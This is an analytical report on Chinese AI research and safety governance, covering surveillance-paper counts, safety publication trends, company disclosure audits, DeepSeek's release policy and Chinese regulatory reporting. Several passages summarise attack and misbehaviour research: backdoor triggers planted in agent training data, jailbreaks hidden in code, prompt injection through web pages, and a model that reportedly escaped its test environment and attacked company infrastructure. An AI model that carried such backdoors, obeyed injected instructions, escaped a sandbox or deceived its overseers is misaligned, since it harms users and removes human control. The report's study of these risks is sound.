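The number of papers counted as surveillance research depends heavily on the definition used. Taipei Times (2021) reported that more than half of the papers by Chinese teams in 2020 were in computer vision and pattern recognition, which it described as the disciplines most used in surveillance. Driverless cars and robots also use both fields, so this figure is at best an upper limit on the share of surveillance research.

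Acharya, Langenkamp and Dunham (2022), in *Trends in AI Research for the Visual Surveillance of Populations*, a study for CSET, looked for specific research problems instead:

1. They started with a collection of over 100 million publications and used a trained classifier to find English-language papers on computer vision from 2015 to 2019. There were about 260,000.
2. A second model read the titles and abstracts and extracted the task each paper addressed, such as detecting objects.
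3. The researchers reviewed the most common and fastest-growing tasks and chose six that could help monitor people. These were recognising faces, actions and emotions, following a person from one camera to another, counting crowds, and detecting attempts to fool a face scanner.
4. They added synonyms, for a total of 39 search terms.

About 14,000 papers matched, or 5.5% of computer vision research worldwide. In China the share was 6%. Computer vision made up 39% of Chinese AI research in 2019, so by this definition about 2% of Chinese AI papers concerned surveillance. The definition is fairly strict, since it leaves out tracking vehicles and cleaning up blurred images. But even with broad terms such as "video surveillance" included, the worldwide share would have been below 7% of computer vision.

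| Visual surveillance papers, 2015–2019 | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Counting every paper in full for each country | 6,293 | 1,894 |
| Dividing joint papers between countries | 5,600 | 1,326 |
| Share written with authors abroad | 21% | 56% |
| Share of the country's computer vision papers (2019) | 6% | 4% |

China published 3.3 times as many surveillance papers as the United States if each country gets full credit for joint papers, and 4.2 times as many if countries split the credit. The ratio is higher with split credit because American researchers write a larger share of their papers with foreign colleagues. China was their most frequent partner, with 525 joint papers, more than a quarter of the American total.

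China published the most surveillance research, but India, Southeast Asia and the Middle East all devoted a larger share of their computer vision research to surveillance. China's lead comes mostly from its large output of AI research and the high share of that output in computer vision (39%, against a world average of 30%).

China's share of surveillance research varies by task, from 32% of papers on emotion recognition to 56% of papers on following people between cameras, according to ID Tech Wire. Worldwide, the number of papers on following people between cameras rose from 150 in 2015 to almost 600 in 2019. In the most cited of the 2019 papers, researchers at Chinese institutes tracked people across six cameras in a supermarket. Acharya and colleagues note that most of the improvement came from general methods for training neural networks, not from new methods for tracking people. In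 a count by topic, this paper would fall under surveillance, while the papers it relied on would fall under general research.

These figures are some evidence against crowding out in research, which the contract studies could not measure. Surveillance made up about 6% of Chinese computer vision research in both 2015 and 2019, and computer vision's share of Chinese AI research was also steady. If police contracts had pulled academics away from other problems, surveillance's share should have grown. However, the shift could have happened before 2015.

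It could also have happened in Chinese-language papers. *The Public AI Research Portfolio of China's Security Forces* (Murdick, Chou and colleagues, 2021) found that people affiliated with the security forces publish the overwhelming majority of their AI research in Chinese, so an English-only count misses most of the work by the researchers closest to the police. They were publishing more AI papers even as their total number of papers fell, and computer vision was their most active AI field.

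### What patents add

Kalluri and colleagues' *Computer-vision research powers surveillance technology* (*Nature*, 2025) traces the use of research in patents. The team analysed more than 19,000 papers and 23,000 patents, most of which focused on detecting humans, according to Scimex's summary for journalists, *Big Brother IS watching you!* In a random sample of 100 papers and patents, 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents extracted data about people (Nature Asia, 2025). Many papers described the people as "objects".

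These percentages are far above CSET's 6% because the test is much wider. It covers software that extracts data about humans, whether to stop a car for a pedestrian or to follow a protester. The wider test is reasonable because the same method can serve both purposes and a paper's title may mention neither. But Kalluri and colleagues' percentages describe computer vision as a whole, so they are not evidence that China is exceptional.

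The number of papers linked to surveillance patents rose fivefold between the 1990s and the 2010s, according to LatestLY. The share of computer vision papers linked to such patents rose less than fivefold, because the field also grew. A patent is evidence that someone wanted to protect an idea, but not that a police force used it.

### Theory and the frontier

The best current measure of influential research is probably the list of the 100 most-cited AI papers in Stanford's 2026 AI Index. China's share rose from 33 papers in 2021 to 41 in 2024, according to Blockport's *US-China AI Gap Narrows; Safety Benchmarks Lag* (2026). The index also counts 50 top-tier models from the United States and 30 from China in 2025. China leads on some cruder measures, such as publication volume, while American patents have more impact.

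China produces two-fifths of the most-cited papers, which would be unlikely if it had neglected research. But the list doesn't separate basic theory from useful tools. The technical report for a popular open-weight model can collect thousands of citations from people who just used the model. China's share could also rise because American companies publish less of what they discover.

The range of topics is less encouraging for China. Caixin's *AI论文跨机构合作占比六成 国际跨机构合作占29.9%* (2026), a news report on an index of frontier AI papers for early 2026, says that mainland Chinese research is the most concentrated on popular topics, while American research covers a wider range. The State Council had asked in AI Plus for several technical paths to be explored in parallel. Researchers who concentrate on the same few topics do little of this, even if their papers are excellent.

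The same index finds that Chinese AI research relies mainly on universities and public institutes, with influence also concentrated in a few leading companies and new laboratories. Company research is spread more widely in the United States. According to Taipei Times, language processing, the field that produced ChatGPT in 2022, made up a smaller share of papers in China in 2020 than in the United States, Britain, Germany or India. The paper counts cannot show whether state demand for cameras caused this difference.

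### Concordia's count of safety papers

The main count of Chinese safety research comes from *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), by the Beijing safety organisation Concordia AI. The report counts papers and preprints to which Chinese authors contributed substantially. It covers only work on large general-purpose models or on AI for scientific research, where misuse could be dangerous. It excludes military AI and most of the "security" half of *anquan*, such as protecting a model's weights from theft, but includes research on AI-enabled cyberattacks and on tricking models into misbehaving.

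By these counting rules, Chinese researchers released nearly 15 safety papers a month in the six months to spring 2024, up from 6 a month in the previous seven months. Concordia's 2026 report puts the monthly number at about 36 in June 2025 and 57 in April 2026, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026).

The growth is almost certainly real, but its pace is less certain because the 2024 figure is a six-month average, the later figures each cover a single month, and conference deadlines can bunch papers together. AI research as a whole has also grown, so safety may not have become a larger share of it. Comparing China with the United States would require counting American papers under the same rules.

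Concordia's list of leading groups shrank from 13 to 11 in 2024, although the number of papers had more than doubled, mainly because Concordia had raised the threshold for inclusion. To qualify that year, a group needed one member who was among the last two or three names on at least three papers. Those places usually go to the senior researchers who guided the work.

The 2026 report lists 28 groups, 20 of them at universities. The most prominent of the others is Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-backed institution that co-authored about one paper in ten. In 2024 the leading university groups included teams at Tsinghua, Peking, Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong. Among companies, Concordia listed ByteDance's Responsible AI team and the American-owned Microsoft Research Asia. It also noted that US-based researchers had done ByteDance's relevant work, so "Chinese" safety research is a looser category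 than the totals suggest.

Alignment, which means getting a model to act as people intend, was the most popular subject in 2024. There was little research on interpretability, and work on scalable oversight, or how people can supervise systems that may outperform them, was preliminary. Concordia AI's selection rules account for some of the shortage of interpretability papers because they exclude small models, which many such studies use. Concordia's *AI Safety in China #23* mentions papers on two newer subjects, safer protein models and the risk that AI agents copy themselves. A 2026 issue, *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, includes work on interpretability.

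### What the researchers publish

Shanghai AI Laboratory mainly supports the Chinese AI industry and pursues technical breakthroughs. IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* points out that safety is not its stated focus, but the laboratory runs OpenCompass, a widely used platform for evaluating models, and has published several safety tests.

One paper tests whether a model's safety training still works when a request in ordinary language is turned into computer code. A model may refuse a dangerous question but answer it when the same words are scattered through a program that it has to complete. If so, it has learned to refuse certain kinds of sentence rather than to avoid the harm. Both developers and attackers can use the test to find this weakness.

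The laboratory's SALAD-Bench is a more conventional set of questions, with more than 200 on subjects that include biological and chemical harm, cyberattacks and psychological manipulation. The laboratory's FLAMES benchmark tests for harmlessness and for Chinese values such as harmony. Concordia counts both as frontier safety research, though a foreign reader might regard part of FLAMES as a test of cultural conformity.

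ByteDance's team has worked on unlearning, in which a developer trains a finished model to lose particular knowledge or stop giving particular answers. This takes much less computation than retraining the model on data without the unwanted material. However, it is hard to remove only what the developer intended and to make sure that a cleverly worded question does not bring the removed material back. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, included one of ByteDance's papers in its list of the best machine-learning safety papers of 2023.

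Researchers at Peking University and Tencent's WeChat AI studied backdoors in AI agents. An attacker plants examples in the training data so that the agent behaves normally until it encounters a trigger. A shopping agent might buy a certain brand whenever a customer asks for shoes. The attacks had substantial success against agents that shop online and agents that use software tools.

All of these papers are public, and some come from a government-backed laboratory. This is evidence against the broad claim that state control keeps Chinese safety research hidden. But researchers can publish freely about AI safety without revealing anything about a Chinese company's products. For example, a team from Tsinghua and the company RealAI tested whether altered images could fool Google's Bard and OpenAI's GPT-4V.

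The total could rise even if officials were censoring the most sensitive results. If they stopped one laboratory from publishing an alarming finding about a Chinese model, the other 57 papers that month would still appear.

### Who pays for it

Nobody appears to have published a total for Chinese spending on AI safety research. Public money probably pays for much of the work, since most of the leading groups are at universities and Shanghai AI Laboratory has government backing. Companies pay for some of the rest.

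Independent researchers have fewer funding options. Nick Corvino wrote in an October 2026 essay for ChinaTalk, quoted by EconoTimes, that they have "basically no money". Donors gave 14.6 billion yuan to scientific research of all kinds in 2023, just under a tenth of the charitable donations that Tsinghua's philanthropy institute and Yishan Data recorded, but those figures do not show how much, if any, went to AI safety.

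Foreign money is difficult to bring into China. A foreign nonprofit has to register an office there or run temporary projects through a Chinese partner, which must receive the funds in its own bank account and record them separately. Corvino argues that the rules and the lack of donors push researchers towards established institutions, while commercial safety companies depend on finding customers. If he is right, the state can shape the field without censoring papers, because researchers who want a steady job must find an institution willing to host their subject. The large share of university groups fits his account, but it would also be expected if universities did most of the research in China.

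### Quality and use

A count gives a minor variation on an old test the same weight as a new method. Concordia tried to allow for this by checking the records of the senior researchers, and found that 8 of the 11 groups in 2024 had someone who had won or been nominated for a best-paper award at a major conference, or who was among the most-cited 2% of scientists in their field. It admits that these measures are incomplete and out of date. They also reflect earlier work, which may have had nothing to do with safety.

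It is even less clear whether developers use any of this research. Nine leading developers published safety results for only 31 of 857 model releases, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), though they may have run other tests privately.

There are some signs that academic work reaches the companies. In October 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter reported on a new safety department at ByteDance and on how DeepSeek limits reward hacking, in which an agent scores well in training without doing the task properly. But reward hacking also makes a model less useful to customers, so DeepSeek would have a reason to fix it even if it cared little about safety. Research on dangers that don't hurt sales, such as help with biological weapons, is a harder test of the connection.

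## Audits of what Chinese developers publish about safety

Academic papers on safety mostly describe methods, but anyone deciding whether to build on a particular Chinese model needs test results for that model, which its developer is usually best placed to supply. China Economic Review reports that SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, looked for published safety results that it could match to specific models. The review covered 857 models released between 2021 and September 15, 2026 by nine developers: Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun, Tencent and Z.ai.

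| What SemiAnalysis found | Releases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Matching result at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| Matching result only after launch | 22 | 2.6% |
| Some safety disclosure, but no matching result | 13 | 1.5% |
| No safety disclosure | 813 | 94.9% |

The two middle rows are differences between SemiAnalysis's published totals. About seven in ten of the matching results appeared only after launch. The delay matters most for open-weight models, because a developer that discovers a dangerous ability after release can't take back copies people have already downloaded.

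### How much the 3.6% depends on what counts as a release

The nine companies averaged 95 releases each in under six years, or roughly one every three weeks. No company builds a new flagship that often, so most of the 857 releases must be smaller sizes, updates and specialised versions. A developer might test the main model and assume that the results hold for its variants. They may not, since further training can weaken a model's safeguards, but the developer would still have done some testing.

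To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each company had released ten flagships, 90 in total, and all 31 results were for those models. The rate for flagships would then be 34%, nearly ten times the headline figure. Even on this generous assumption, about two-thirds of the flagships would have no published result, and only 10% would have had one by launch.

Early models probably distort the percentage less. If 250 of the releases came out before 2024 and none had a result, removing them would raise the rate from 3.6% to 5.1%.

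All 857 releases are Chinese, so there is no American percentage to compare with the 3.6%. American companies also release small and specialised models, and many of those would fail the same test. The 3.6% can't be compared with the American Security Project's finding that 60% of American companies published detailed information on novel risks, because that study counted companies rather than releases. A developer with one thorough report and 94 undocumented releases would count towards the 60%, but only about 1% of its releases would count as documented.

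A model may also have been tested even if no result was published. In September 2025 DIGITIMES relayed a South China Morning Post report, based on unnamed sources, that DeepSeek had quietly completed an evaluation of frontier risks. The evaluation's scope and timing are unknown. State testing can leave the public equally uninformed. CAICT, the industry ministry's research academy, has found high risks in Chinese models but mostly hasn't named the models, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

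### Nine companies on one scale

The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index avoids two of these problems. It covers American, Chinese and European companies, and its risk assessment grades apply to each company's current flagship models.

The institute gathered public evidence up to June 3, 2026, including research papers, benchmark results and model cards (the fact sheets that developers publish with a model). It also sent the companies a survey on subjects such as whistleblowing and outside testing. Seven experts then graded each company in six areas covering 37 indicators, and the institute averaged their grades. The panel included Yi Zeng, who heads a safety institute in Beijing, and researchers from North America and Britain.

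| Company | Score (maximum 4.3) | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety framework | Information sharing | Answered survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | B+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | B- | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | B- | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | D | No |
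| xAI | 0.65 | D- | F | D | D | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- | F | D- | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | D- | No |

All three Chinese companies failed on risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous capabilities, trials of whether a model helps people do harm, independent review and outside testing before release. The flagships were also doing badly, at least until June, so minor versions can't be the whole reason for SemiAnalysis's low count. But the index leaves out Moonshot, MiniMax, ByteDance and the other developers in that count, and its evidence ends before Moonshot released Kimi K3.

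DeepSeek's grade had fallen from a D in the winter 2025 edition to an F, and Z.ai's from a D to a D-, while Alibaba's stayed at D-. Grades also fell outside China, for OpenAI and xAI.

Reviewers did praise Alibaba for disclosing more than its peers about its models' tendency to act against their users' or developers' intentions. They also praised Z.ai for being more open than the other Chinese companies and for building some safety research into its products. Z.ai was the only one of the three to answer the survey, but this seems to have had little effect on its overall score, which was just 0.01 above Alibaba's.

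The index has weaknesses as a measure of openness. The reviewers chose their own weights, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether the reviewers agreed on a D- or were divided. Two of the ten information-sharing indicators concern reporting to a G7 process and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Chinese companies have less reason than American ones to take part in either. A third indicator is whether the company answered the institute's own survey.

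### "Complete passivity"

None of the three Chinese companies had published a safety framework when the institute collected its evidence. Z.ai and Alibaba still received a D- in that area. The institute says all three companies' ratings largely reflect China's regulatory environment "rather than independent safety leadership", which means it gave them some credit for rules the government had imposed on them.

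In its winter edition, the Future of Life Institute had counted those rules in the companies' favour, along with voluntary national standards that set out a process for managing AI risks. By the summer, the reviewers were urging the companies to do their own safety research. They described relying entirely on government guidance to prevent catastrophe from highly advanced AI as "complete passivity".

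The complaint suggests how the state could reduce openness without censoring anyone. A company that expects the regulator to decide which risks matter has less reason to write and publish its own rules. American companies have had more need to do so, because for years no regulator was going to write rules for them. But the institute makes this criticism of Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek in identical words, so it is a general judgement about Chinese companies, not a close study of how each one makes decisions.

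### The comparison with xAI and Mistral

If Chinese state control were the main reason for poor safety practices, companies outside China should do clearly better. Three of them do, with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind averaging 2.32, against 0.74 for the three Chinese companies.

The difference almost disappears below those leaders, where Meta, xAI and Mistral average 0.77. On information sharing, the area most relevant to secrecy, these three received a D+, a D and a D-, while the Chinese companies received two Ds and a D-. The Chinese companies did better on current harms, which is consistent with China's binding rules on content labels, since watermarking is one of the indicators. They did worse on risk assessment, and worse than Meta and xAI, but not Mistral, on safety frameworks.

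Six companies are too few to show whether state control contributes to these failures. It could be one cause in China, even though xAI and Mistral failed without it.

Company size explains little of the differences in scores. Alibaba and the much smaller Z.ai scored almost the same, and Anthropic ranked above Google DeepMind, which belongs to one of the world's largest companies.

A company's distance from the frontier is a better explanation. The three developers with the highest safety scores also make many of the most capable models, and a company whose models trail theirs can argue that it adds little to the existing danger. Moonshot's technicians made a version of this argument when they told Colville that they had too little compute to worry about superintelligence. However, being behind the frontier doesn't explain why a company would withhold the tests it has run.

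How a company distributes its models may also matter. The four companies without a framework in the index, Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral, are all known for open-weight models. A framework is partly a promise to hold back a dangerous model, and a company gives up more by making that promise when it relies on free downloads to become known and find customers. Meta is a partial exception, because it published a framework after building its reputation on open weights.

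Companies also publish to win over investors. Sarah Sun, who runs the AI Governance Exchange, a Singapore nonprofit, told the South China Morning Post that OpenAI and Anthropic publish risk reports partly to support fundraising, according to DIGITIMES. The same article says Chinese companies have reason to be discreet because officials are watchful about AI risks and companies fear damaging market confidence. Such discretion would be an effect of state control even if no official told a company to keep a result secret. The fundraising argument has limits, though, since xAI and Mistral have raised large sums despite their failing grades.

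Legal duties have a clearer effect. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or expanded frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. Chinese law mainly requires companies to report to the regulator, so they can comply without publishing much. But legal duties aren't enough by themselves. Mistral came last even though it is based in the EU, which has some of the strictest AI rules in the world.

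These explanations leave a smaller role for Chinese state control than a simple comparison with Anthropic or OpenAI would suggest. The state probably affects disclosure most by not requiring it. A Chinese rule requiring developers to publish their test results would be a good test of this, because any remaining secrecy would be harder to blame on the companies.

### Training data and a late result in *Nature*

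Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) publishes a transparency index that covers how companies build their models as well as risk. The December 2025 edition came with a separate assessment of each company.

Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* found that DeepSeek had explained how it acquired data for V3, one of its main models, but had not said whether material such as e-books came from its own web crawling or from existing public datasets. DeepSeek had also disclosed that some web pages in its data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so its own model might have learned from them indirectly. It said it had not intentionally added such answers during the "cooldown", a late phase of the initial training.

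This statement is unusually frank for a company that American officials accuse of copying American models, but it covers only one phase of training and doesn't rule out the use of OpenAI's outputs in later phases. A company can therefore be fairly open about its methods and still omit the detail that outsiders most want.

DeepSeek has also published a general explanation of how it trains its models, which it says is meant to protect users' right to know. The explanation helps users understand what a chatbot is, but it does not cover how well a particular model resists misuse.

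DeepSeek's first published safety evaluation appeared in *Nature* in September 2025. According to a summary in Longterm Wiki's *DeepSeek Warns of Jailbreak Risks in Open-Source AI Models*, it found that open models, including DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5, were particularly vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. The evaluation disclosed a weakness in DeepSeek's own model, but it came eight months after the company released R1 for anyone to download.

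### Promises made in Seoul and in China

Some companies had already promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris AI summit in February 2025. This promise was one of the voluntary commitments that the British and South Korean governments announced at the previous summit, in Seoul in May 2024. The commitments also encouraged companies to identify red lines for worrying capabilities and to plan what they would do if a model crossed them (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

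Z.ai was one of the original signatories, along with Mistral and xAI. xAI has published a framework, but the Future of Life Institute considers its thresholds effectively non-binding because no procedure connects them to release decisions. Z.ai and Mistral still had no framework in June 2026, more than a year after the deadline they had agreed to. Since Mistral is French, it is hard to attribute both failures to Chinese officials alone.

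In December 2024, DeepSeek and sixteen other Chinese companies signed a set of domestic commitments. According to a Carnegie text reproduced by Longterm Wiki, these are strongly similar to the Seoul commitments. The companies promised to have testers attack their models to look for severe threats, and to be open about what their most advanced models can and cannot do.

It is hard to judge whether the companies kept their commitments on testing, because a company can attack its own models in private. Their record on openness was poor. DeepSeek published its first evaluation nine months after it signed, and SemiAnalysis found only 31 matching results across nearly six years. That total isn't broken down by year, so the commitments may have led to some improvement that it doesn't show.

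The institute found that four American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had also weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approached a red line. Outsiders could see what had changed because the companies had published their frameworks before softening them, which would not be possible with a framework that was never published.

### DeepSeek's policy on systemic risk

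DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its systemic risk policy on December 3, 2026, so the index's finding that the company has no framework is now out of date. 每日经济新闻's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (2026), a news report, quotes the summary's opening, where the company says frontier models may already show the potential to cause systemic harm.

DeepSeek's policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It defines loss of control as a situation where people can no longer reliably guide, alter or shut down a model. Its examples include models that copy or improve themselves, deceive people, seek power or resist changes to their goals, as *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* (赵, 2026) reports. These are close to the concerns of American safety researchers. The four risks do not include political content.

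A model goes through several steps before release:

1. Testers ask what the model can do in each of the four areas, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk enough. A model that is able to deceive people but not inclined to is a different case from one that does so readily.
2. If DeepSeek plans to release the weights, testers repeat the work without the filters that protect its online service, because those filters don't come with a downloaded model.
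3. DeepSeek compares the model with the strongest open-weight model and with the leading models that companies offer only through controlled services. It then assigns a tier in each area, ignoring the model's overall ranking.
4. Staff estimate how likely and how severe each harm is, how uncertain they are, and how much the model would add to existing risk, both alone and cumulatively.

| Tier in a given area | How the model compares | Conditions for releasing the weights |
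|---|---|---|
| L1 | Weaker than the strongest open-weight model | Standard safety assessment |
| L2 | At least as strong as that model, but below the leading closed models | Analysis against red lines, safeguards, tests without filters, consideration of a phased release, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the level of the leading closed models | No release unless the analysis finds a documented safety margin below the red lines; committee approval |

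*刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026), a long news article, gives the fullest account of these conditions. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, switch to another version or remove the dangerous capability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). Approval for the online service doesn't extend to the weights (ChinaTechNews, *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI*, 2026), so DeepSeek could sell access to a model whose weights it refuses to release.

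A model's tier depends on what other companies have released. Suppose the best open-weight model scores 60 on a test of hacking ability and the best closed model scores 90. A new DeepSeek model that scores 65 would be L2. If a rival had released an open-weight model scoring 70 the week before, the same DeepSeek model would be L1 and would not need the committee's approval.

A sensible argument for this rule is that attackers gain little from a model weaker than one they can already download. But if every developer followed it, one reckless release would loosen the release conditions for all the others. DeepSeek requires its staff to estimate a model's cumulative contribution to risk, which could catch this problem if the committee gives the estimate enough weight.

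The upper threshold moves as well. If the best closed model's score rose from 90 to 120, a DeepSeek model scoring 100 would be L2, although it would be more capable than any model that existed when DeepSeek wrote the policy. It would still need an analysis against the red lines, but the policy explicitly requires a safety margin only for L3. In October, Epoch AI put the best open-weight model six to seven months behind the closed frontier in cyber abilities, so the L3 rule may rarely apply for now.

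The steps also focus on release. Liang wants each DeepSeek model to speed up work on the next one. A model that improves itself would be most worrying in this kind of internal use, which neither the download rules nor the online service rules would necessarily limit.

The committee will have at least seven members, drawn from management and from the security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* adds that the committee may invite outside experts when necessary. ChinaTechNews reports that the teams evaluating safety must be independent of those managing releases. However, the committee makes the final decision, and its members are company staff, some of whom are responsible for launching products.

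DeepSeek relies on expert judgement, sets no fixed numerical limits and has not promised to publish its full analyses of safety margins. American frameworks have some of the same faults. The Future of Life Institute also tells Anthropic to replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones, and it wants to end the power of OpenAI's leaders to override their safety advisers. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026), a news report, expresses doubt that companies will keep self-imposed promises once safety conflicts with profit.

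One of DeepSeek's promises, which will be easy to check, is that every general-purpose model it releases will come with a model card that states which risks DeepSeek assessed, summarises the results, including those of outside tests, and gives the reasons for release. If DeepSeek keeps this promise, each of these releases will have a matching result by launch. SemiAnalysis found one for only nine of 857 releases.

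### Why DeepSeek published now

DeepSeek's policy is the best evidence so far that Chinese officials do not forbid developers to publish safety frameworks. DeepSeek is probably the most closely watched AI company in China, it posted the policy on its own website, and Chinese newspapers reported it. Officials could still object later, and a summary that withholds the most sensitive analysis is a weaker test of what they will allow than full publication would be.

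Several pressures could have led DeepSeek to publish the policy. The company took its first outside investment in May and raised a larger round in the autumn, which fits Sun's argument about fundraising. 刘 notes that, among its American rivals, Anthropic had put off the first stage of training its next model from November to January, and OpenAI said on November 18 that it had paused some internal training to meet its safety standards. About a week before the policy appeared, Concordia AI published an evaluation that DeepSeek had commissioned. Officials may have encouraged all this in private, but the public record doesn't show it.

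Like DeepSeek, MiniMax has changed course. It announced in December 2026 that its new M4 model could break some modern cryptographic schemes, escape from a restricted test environment and attack the company's own infrastructure. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026) reports that MiniMax removed some capabilities from the public version and will offer them only to a limited set of approved Chinese research institutions. The article appeared in the Global Times, a state newspaper, which presented the announcement as a sign of responsibility. State media thus publicised an alarming result about a Chinese model, though the result also advertised the model's capabilities.

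## Safety information that goes to the state

MiniMax could decide what to tell the public about M4. But a company that opens a chatbot to the Chinese public must disclose what the regulator requires, and most of that information stays in official files.

### One chatbot, before and after launch

Suppose a company in Hangzhou wants to offer its own language model as a chatbot. Its main duties come from the Interim Measures on generative AI services, which the CAC and six other agencies brought into force in August 2023. *破解AI治理难题，立法该如何发力？* (钟, 2026), an article from the prosecutors' newspaper, cites a lawyer who explains that the measures are departmental rules, which rank below a law but which companies still have to obey.

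The company first tests its chatbot with its own bank of questions on TC260's 31 risks. TC260 set pass marks in the 2024 version of its requirements. Testers draw at least 1,000 questions from the bank, and at least 90% of the chatbot's answers must be acceptable. A second bank has questions the chatbot should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95% of those drawn. A third has questions it should answer, on subjects such as Chinese history, ethnicity and the political system. It may refuse no more than 5% of these, so a company can't pass by making its chatbot refuse everything sensitive.

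The company then files with the CAC's provincial office, and the national CAC gives the final clearance. The filing contains the self-assessment, the rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and the test questions. Officials can question the chatbot themselves. Under the 2023 measures they can also demand details of the training data and algorithms, but must keep trade secrets confidential.

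After launch, the company has to stop illegal output, retrain the model if necessary and report the matter to the authorities. Since September 2025 it has had to put visible labels on AI-generated content and hidden ones in the file's metadata. A separate rule on cybersecurity incidents took effect in November 2025. If hackers steal the personal data of more than a million users, for example, the company has four hours to tell the provincial CAC.

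| Stage | What the company hands over | Who sees it | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security assessment | Test results and evidence for each requirement | Provincial and national CAC | No results |
| Registration | Labelling rules, blocked keywords, test questions | Provincial and national CAC | Service name, company and filing number; a short description of the algorithm |
| Content rules | Reports of illegal output or use | CAC and other agencies | Labels on AI-generated content |
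| Serious cybersecurity incident | First report within four hours; a review within 30 days of dealing with it | Provincial CAC, and the national CAC in major cases | Whatever the company or officials announce |
| Software vulnerability | Technical details within two days | Industry ministry, police and the national cyber emergency team | A fix or a warning, if there is one |

The 2023 measures exempt any model that a company develops or uses without offering it to the public in China. A developer could therefore use its strongest model internally for months to help build the next one without having to register it. If that model behaved deceptively during testing, neither the content rules nor the incident rule would clearly require the company to report the behavior.

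### Software flaws and the two-day rule

China's rules on software vulnerabilities took effect in September 2021, before ChatGPT was released. A company that learns of a security hole in its own product must report it within two days to a database run by the industry ministry. The ministry shares these reports with the police and with CNCERT, the national cyber emergency team. Researchers generally may not publish a vulnerability before a fix exists, or give unpublished details to any foreign organisation except the product's maker.

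The rules only encourage people to report flaws in somebody else's product, but a large company may in practice have to report them. In late 2021, engineers at Alibaba's cloud business found a severe flaw in Log4j, a free program used worldwide, and told the American foundation that maintains it. The ministry suspended a security partnership with the company for six months because the company had not promptly reported the flaw to the ministry.

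Some AI flaws clearly fall under these rules, since chatbots and agents run on ordinary software. In February 2026, the ministry warned in its database of "relatively high security risks" in some versions of OpenClaw, an AI agent that was spreading quickly in China, according to Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China. The next month, CNCERT warned that instructions hidden in web pages could make the agent leak data. The Ministry of State Security, the civilian intelligence service, then published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual" for OpenClaw users, which was widely discussed on social media. Officials can evidently publicise AI risks quickly when they want users to act on them.

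Flaws in a model's behaviour are harder to classify. According to ChinAI, researchers at Peking University found that a short prompt about the distance between two paths in a tree made DeepSeek's R1 reason endlessly. An attacker could use such a prompt to tie up a server, so it resembles an ordinary software vulnerability. A jailbreak that gets a model to explain how to make a poison is further from what the rules describe, because there may be no faulty code to repair. A model's skill at hacking other companies' systems isn't a flaw in the product. MiniMax would probably have had to report a hole in its test environment that M4 used to escape, but not M4's behaviour in exploiting it.

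### CAICT's tests

In July 2025 CAICT, the industry ministry's research academy, released risk ratings for 15 models: nine of Alibaba's Qwen models, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. It rated one "controllable" (the mildest grade), three low, nine medium and two high.

A state-affiliated think tank, apparently CAICT, tested models that write code and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks, according to AI Safety in China. A Western safety researcher would recognise this as a test for dangerous misuse. A joint test of DeepSeek's R1 by CAICT and Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, was closer to censorship. They found that 6% of the model's reasoning touched on "sensitive categories" and called this a new kind of content risk.

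CAICT has anonymised most of its results. It reported, for instance, that one Chinese reasoning model's rate of harmful output rose by 200% when testers tried to provoke it. That could mean a rise from 1% to 3% or from 20% to 60%. Without the model's name, customers can't avoid it and other researchers can't repeat the test. Anonymity may persuade companies to take part, since CAICT relies on an industry alliance to recruit them.

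The published tests have also varied in scope. CAICT's first benchmark, in April 2024, covered whether a model sought power or was hostile to humanity. ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* notes that the early 2025 update reported only on hallucination, or made-up answers. All 15 models tested had hallucination rates above 10%.

CAICT widened the benchmark again in February 2026. Version 2.0 adds a frontier safety category that includes deception, loss of control, self-awareness and misuse in dangerous fields. It also adds tests for agents and for industries such as energy and finance. A few months earlier, the think tank that tested the coding models had ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term.

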